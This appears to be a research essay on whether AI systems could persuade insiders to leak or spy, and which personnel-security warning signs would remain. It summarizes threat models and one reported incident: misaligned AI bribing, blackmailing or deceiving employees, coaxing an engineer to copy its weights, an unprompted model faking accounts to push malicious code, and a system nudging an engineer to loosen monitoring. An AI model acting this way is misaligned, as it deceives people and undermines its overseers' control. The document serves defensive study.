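Medical records are a better guide to who is affected than individual cases, which get attention because they are unusual. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical center and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made a psychosis worse. The true number is probably higher, because staff would have recorded chatbot use only if they knew about it.

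Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 people were in their first psychotic episode, but this is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill, because 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 185 reports sent to a support group, about half of them by relatives, partners and others who knew the person affected. Previous mental illness appears in 32% of the reports, which is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about it. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis.

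The reports show what other people can notice when things go badly wrong. Social isolation appears in 57% of them, a relationship breakdown in 33%, job loss in 17% and lost sleep in 16%. Relatives and friends were much more likely than the people affected to describe a loss of insight, meaning the affected person could no longer recognize that something was wrong. But a relative who noticed nothing would not have sent a report, so the study cannot show how often these changes go unnoticed.

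### Distressed people, heavy users and everyone else

Ordinary people can change their opinions after talking to an AI system. In the debate experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, defined by traits such as age, politics and personality. Most of the documented cases of delusions and dangerous plans, however, involve someone who was already ill, distressed or using drugs.

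The evidence on heavy chatbot users conflicts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. The trial found that chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Both results could be right if lonely people choose to use chatbots more.

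Heavy users may also be easier to persuade. In the eight-week experiment, the effect was larger among the heaviest users. It was also larger among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for those who did not), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The think tank RAND found 49 documented cases of chatbot-related delusions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that RAND considers these delusions unlikely to affect key national security jobs in the near term and is more concerned about deliberate manipulation of selected people. This seems right, because someone losing touch with reality would struggle to keep a sensitive job, and a recruiter would have little use for a source who cannot think clearly.

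### No known case of an insider persuaded by AI

Recent insider cases in the news do not provide evidence that an AI persuaded an insider to act. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the guilty plea of Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee caught in an FBI sting. There is no sign that a chatbot influenced him. The OpenAI employee in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* is accused of using AI as a tool, not of acting on its suggestion.

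Foreign hackers already use AI to impersonate recruiters (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*), but people still direct these operations.

The lack of a known case of an AI persuading an insider to spy is weak evidence that it has not happened. Herbig's database gained two or three new spies a year. At that rate, perhaps ten people who will eventually appear in such a database have started spying since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many of them may not have been caught yet. For a case to become known, investigators would also have to find the spy's conversations with the AI and recognize that they mattered.

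An even larger gap is that none of the experiments asked anyone to break the law, betray a colleague or risk prison. Moving someone's opinion by 12 points on a 100-point scale, or getting a supporter to sign a petition, is very different from getting a cleared employee to steal secrets.

But the average effect can be small even when a few people are strongly affected. In the earlier example of a million cleared employees and 20 spies, an AI system that persuaded one employee in 50,000 would double the number of spies. An experiment with 76,977 people would be expected to include only one or two people that persuadable, too few to noticeably change the average.

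## Which warning signs would remain if the recruiter were an AI

There is no known case of an insider persuaded by an AI, so the warning signs such people would show can only be inferred by analogy with insiders who acted alone or were recruited by another person. For each sign seen in those insiders, the inference depends on what caused it and whether that cause would still exist if an AI did the persuading.

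The analogy could easily fail. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can offer AI security, describes human insiders as still hard to understand and manage after decades of effort. It also finds that the two fields have not exchanged ideas in any meaningful way.

### Published arguments about AI recruiters

Some writers picture a foreign intelligence service using an AI system to find and talk to possible sources. Others worry about a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend) persuading employees of the company that runs it.

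*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, describes how an intelligence service could use AI to recruit spies. An AI system could search online for people who seem frustrated at work or withdrawn, keep up friendly conversations with hundreds of them for months, then mention a person's own grievance when asking for secrets. SCSP wants US agencies to adopt this method and expects China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to use it too, but warns that without firm limits the AI might also exploit a personal tragedy.

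Yet SCSP also argues that building the trust needed for betrayal is something "an algorithm cannot perform". In its fictional example, a human officer takes over after about a week of messages. Recent cases give some reason to doubt that a human officer needs to take over, because Korbein Schultz, Jinchao Wei and David Slater all began passing material to recruiters they knew only online. But all three thought they were dealing with a person, so their cases don't show that anyone would take the same risk for a recruiter they knew was an AI.

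Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, is less sure in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that persuasion is a uniquely human skill. He writes that AI models already rival people at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings". He also describes a motive that hardly appears in the older studies. Some people who work on AI worry about its dangers and may care more about whether it is developed safely than about which country wins.

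Mulligan also argues that as tailored persuasion improves, people should rationally put less trust in any message that does not come in person. This distrust would protect insiders only if they acted on it, and Wei accepted his recruiter's offer even though he recognized it as espionage.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, consider AI systems that companies use internally. A system might bribe an employee by promising a future reward, blackmail him with something he once told it, or deceive him. It might also persuade him that it has moral rights and that the company's restrictions violate them, so that he helps it in good faith. Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which a system earns a team's trust through useful work and gradually persuades its members to loosen the rules. They thought the models of 2025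 probably could not sustain such a campaign.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, wrote five scenarios set in AI companies. In one, a lead security engineer forms an emotional bond with an AI system, which gets the engineer to copy out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight researchers assessed the scenarios and estimated, on average, that access to a scheming AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. But they disagreed widely about which scenarios were most dangerous, and about whether an emotional bond could be quite effective. These estimates are opinions, and Levy and colleagues have not yet run the experiments with human participants that they propose.

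An AI has made at least one real attempt at persuasion, though its target was not an insider with secrets. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. According to Levy and colleagues, nobody had prompted it to do this. It used one false account to submit the code and another to endorse it, emailed the maintainer to press for approval, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. Vigilant people stopped it. The available warning signs were in the accounts and messages, so knowing about the maintainer's debts or marriage would not have helped a security office detect the attempt.

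Safety planning can overlook this kind of influence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) with British guidance on human insiders. The safety case did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence employees harmfully.

### Debt, grievance and loss

Debts, grievances and bereavements usually exist before any recruiter appears. They would remain common among insiders persuaded by an AI if it mainly persuaded people in difficulty.

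How common visible difficulties would be among insiders persuaded by an AI system depends on how much more easily the system persuades people who have them. Suppose that the system talks to every employee and that 10% of them, an invented figure, are in visible difficulty.

| How easily the AI persuades people in difficulty | Share of persuaded insiders who are in visible difficulty |
|---|---|
| As easily as anyone else | 10% |
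| 5 times as easily | 36% |
| 9 times as easily | 50% |
| 20 times as easily | 69% |

Most of the persuaded insiders would show the sign only if people in difficulty were more than nine times as easy to persuade as their colleagues. Nobody has measured this ratio. Most of the chatbot cases involve people who were already ill or distressed, which suggests that the ratio is high, but the persuasion experiments changed the opinions of many kinds of people.

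A foreign service could also have its AI look for frustrated or withdrawn employees, as SCSP imagines. Most of the insiders it persuaded would then be in difficulty, even if everyone were equally easy to persuade. But approaching people online takes so few resources that the service might not bother to choose whom to approach.

Debt may become a less important warning sign than other personal troubles. It matters in many spy cases because someone offers money, which an AI system that only talks does not provide. A grievance is more likely to remain a warning sign, because a person can discuss it with the AI every evening and be told each time that he is right.

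### Foreign contacts, travel and payment

Warning signs from the contact depend mostly on who receives the material. Jaros and colleagues could identify the actual or intended recipient for 71 of their 83 people, and for 63 of those it was a foreign person, organization or government. This is a large part of why foreign contacts are so common in the data.

If a foreign service runs the AI system, the service still has to receive the secrets, and it may pay for them or send a person to take over from the AI. Travel and meetings would probably be rarer, as they already are when human recruiters work by message. If an ordinary chatbot merely encourages an employee, he would be a volunteer who still has to find a recipient, and the usual signs of contact could appear when he approached an embassy or a journalist. All of these signs could be missing if the espionage benefited the AI system itself,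 since talking to it might be part of the employee's job.

Ties to family and friends abroad often exist before any recruiter appears. An AI system with no foreign sponsor would have no reason to favor people with such ties, so the ties should be about as common among persuaded insiders as among everyone else. Treating them as a warning sign would then be even less fair than it is now.

### Unusual access and missing material

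A stolen document has to leave the building or the network, whether a person or an AI persuaded the thief. In the 45 cases where Jaros and colleagues knew the method, 17 people carried material out in a container such as a briefcase, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten sent it by email or fax. The researchers recommended fewer places to print and random physical inspections, neither of which depends on knowing a thief's motive.

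However, a persuaded insider may not need to steal anything. In Levy and colleagues' other scenarios, people relax a safety standard, drop a promising research program, approve faulty code or suppress a security alert. These decisions could all fall within a person's normal authority, so access records would show nothing unusual. The better safeguard is to require a second person's approval, which Levy and colleagues suggest for transferring a model's weights and for changing the restricted environments in which models run.

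The table shows how an AI recruiter is expected to affect each sign. The last column rates the evidence for that effect, not for the sign's value in ordinary spy cases.

| Sign | What produces it | Expected effect of an AI recruiter | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | The person's life | Less common if nobody offers money | Weak; inferred from the role of payment |
| Grievance at work | The person's life | Remains if the appeal works mainly on people in difficulty | Weak; cases and experiments point different ways |
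| Bereavement, divorce or isolation | The person's life | Remains on the same condition | Weak; most of the cases involve illness |
| Foreign ties and unreported contacts | The contact | Remain if a foreign service is behind the AI; otherwise no more common than among colleagues | Moderate; follows from who receives the material |
| Travel and meetings | The contact | Rarer | Moderate; human recruiters already work online |
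| Payment and unexplained wealth | The contact | Often missing | Moderate; most recent spies received no payment |
| Talking about the theft | A wish to confide or impress | May become rarer | Very weak; a few cases, which conflict |
| Access beyond the job | The act | Remains for theft; missing if the person acts within his authority | Fairly strong; does not depend on motive |
| Material taken home | The act | Remains if the person takes documents | Fairly strong; does not depend on motive |

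### Persuading someone in crisis

Ruth, a hypothetical analyst at a defense agency, loses a promotion she had expected in March, and her brother dies in May. She starts talking to an AI system every evening. At first it comforts her. By August it agrees with her that the agency has cheated her, and it argues that the public deserves to know what she knows. In September she opens reports outside her subject and takes copies home.

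Her manager knows about the promotion and the death, and the agency's computers record the September searches, so the signs from her life and from the act remain. The signs from the contact are missing because there is no foreign contact, trip or payment.

Ruth resembles volunteers such as Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist who was bitter, humiliated and alone on the night he crossed into East Berlin. The critical pathway model would fit her quite well. An investigator who never saw her conversations with the AI would record an ordinary case of a bereaved and disgruntled employee. The databases could therefore come to include some insiders influenced by AI without anyone recognizing that influence.

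Ruth's manager could have offered her help in May without knowing anything about the AI system. The manager may mainly have lost information, because Ruth might have complained to a colleague if she had not been complaining to a chatbot.

### Persuading a settled person by argument

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI would be more like a trusted adviser than the salesman people imagine. The adviser is nearly always right, so its user has no particular reason to check the one claim that is false. In the post's example, an AI turns a busy politician against a longtime aide. A think tank report and emails from constituents seem to confirm what the AI says about the aide, but the AI has written or influenced them too.

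The post assumes a very capable AI with hostile aims and no precautions against it. Even then, it predicts that the AI would persuade people only of things somewhat outside what they would normally accept.

Daniel, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company, has no debts, likes his job and gets good reviews. For a year an AI system has helped him find faults in his code, and he has come to rely on it. When monitoring comes up, the system starts to mention that one monitoring rule is slowing safety research. It gives accurate evidence but leaves out the evidence on the other side. Daniel checks two of its claims, finds both true, and approves an exemption from the rule.

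Almost none of the familiar signs appear. Daniel is not in crisis, he has no suspicious contacts, and approving exemptions is part of his job.

Like Ana Montes, Daniel has excellent evaluations and no obvious troubles. But Montes knew she was working for Cuba and hid it, while Daniel thinks he is helping his employer. He has no reason to be secretive and may well argue for the exemption in meetings, where a colleague could ask what evidence the AI left out. Arguing openly would not make him a suspect, because employees who think a rule is bad do the same, so it makes more sense to check the decision than to investigate him.

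The eight-week chatbot experiment is some evidence against this story, because occasional biased remarks hardly changed people's political views. Daniel might be easier to influence, since he has no strong opinion about the monitoring rule and trusts the system's technical judgment. But nobody has tested this over a similar period.

### Growing emotional dependence

A person may also come to care about an AI system and want to please it. This resembles the cases of Sharon Scranage and David Slater, whose recruiters used affection, and to some extent that of Wei, who said he had considered his recruiter a friend. Jaros and colleagues recorded ingratiation as a motive for nine people, and for two people they recorded the wish to please an intimate partner who was a known or suspected plant. Because these groups may overlap, they make up 11% to 14% of the 79 people with a known motive.

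Wilder wrote in 2017 that devices can have a strong "holding power" over their users. She thought people who find life online more rewarding than anything else were particularly vulnerable, but she had no data on such people. Her view fits some accounts of AI companions, though experiments have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots make their users lonelier. The researchers surveyed by Levy and colleagues were also divided about emotional bonds.

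If an insider did come to depend on an AI, a partner or relative would probably notice before a manager did. Slater's online relationship produced few visible signs at work. The sign would be long private conversations at home, which the family might reasonably take for an affair, a hobby or a way of coping with stress. Dependence could also grow out of a crisis. Ruth might become both angry at her agency and attached to the system that sympathized with her, and a manager would then see much the same signs as before.

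### Would an AI confidant absorb the talk?

Twenty-one of the 83 people in the exfiltration study told someone who was not involved about the theft. Such talk is one of the few warning signs that are rare among innocent employees. It could become rarer if people confided in an AI system instead, since an AI is always available, does not get bored and has no duty to report anyone. If half of the 21 had told only an AI, about ten would still have told a person, but only four or five would have told a colleague, compared with nine in the actual data.

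Jaswant Singh Chail's case supports this argument. He told his chatbot weeks in advance that he planned to kill the Queen, while lying to almost everyone else.

Chelsea Manning, however, confided in Adrian Lamo even though she was already chatting regularly with a WikiLeaks contact, so having one confidant did not remove her wish for another. Jack Teixeira wanted to impress a group of friends, and a private conversation with an AI would probably have been a poor substitute. Insiders who want comfort may therefore be more likely than those who want admiration to confide in an AI instead of other people.

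People also tell others about their chatbots, as the patient in Shah and Morrin's case did at the hospital. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens, or on whether people are as open when the conversation concerns a crime.

Conversations with an AI system can also leave detailed records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who wanted to reach her brother through a "full consciousness download". Her logs showed that ChatGPT told her this was impossible, but also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Investigators rarely get such a precise account of how a person's thinking changed.

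But records help to explain a case more than they help anyone notice it, because someone first needs a reason to read them and the legal authority to do so. An employer can screen records automatically in its own systems, but this has limits. When Levy and colleagues tested AI judges on conversations written by other AI models, the judges were generally good at recognizing biased answers to factual questions if they had the source documents, but could not do it without them. They did better with matters of opinion. A judge without the right documents might therefore have missed the bias in the advice Daniel received.

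Screening private conversations could also harm employees. One who thinks her agency reads what she tells a chatbot about her grief may stop talking about it altogether, even if the conversations were helping her.

### Possible new signs

Psychiatrists have begun to list the signs other people might notice when a chatbot harms someone. Psych News' *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* groups them under thought, mood, behavior and sleep. These signs of illness are a good reason to get someone medical help, but there is no evidence that they predict spying or leaking, and an insider like Daniel would show none of them.

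Three other changes seem more relevant to persuasion, but each would produce many false positives:

| Possible new sign | Why it might appear | Innocent people who would also show it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from colleagues and friends | The AI system replaces other company | People who are depressed, grieving, caring for a relative or working from home |
| Long hours of AI use | Persuasion or dependence takes time | Programmers, analysts, students and people who enjoy it |
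| An abrupt change of view | The person has accepted a new argument | People who have changed their politics or religion, started a relationship or learned something new |

Long hours of AI use are probably the least useful of these signs. Suppose 3% of a million cleared employees were heavy users, and AI had persuaded ten insiders. Even if all ten were among the 30,000 heavy users, they would make up only one in 3,000 of them. The share of heavy users could soon be much larger than 3%, because many employers want their staff to use AI.

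Managers who watched for abrupt changes of view would miss the slow persuasion that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, though such a change sounds like a more specific sign. They would also have to keep track of what employees believe, and stated opinions can be misleading. Victor Manuel Rocha pretended to be a conservative, and Edward Snowden had once condemned leakers. A change of view followed soon by a sudden interest in files outside the person's job would be a better reason to ask questions, mostly because of the file access.

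Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that an AI system could create an informal network of employees who argue for giving it more freedom. If several people who use the same system start making the same unusual argument for loosening its restrictions, an organization could check whether their evidence comes from independent sources or only from that system. The employees may have persuaded one another, or they may be right. Either way, the organization can test the argument without treating any of them as a suspect.
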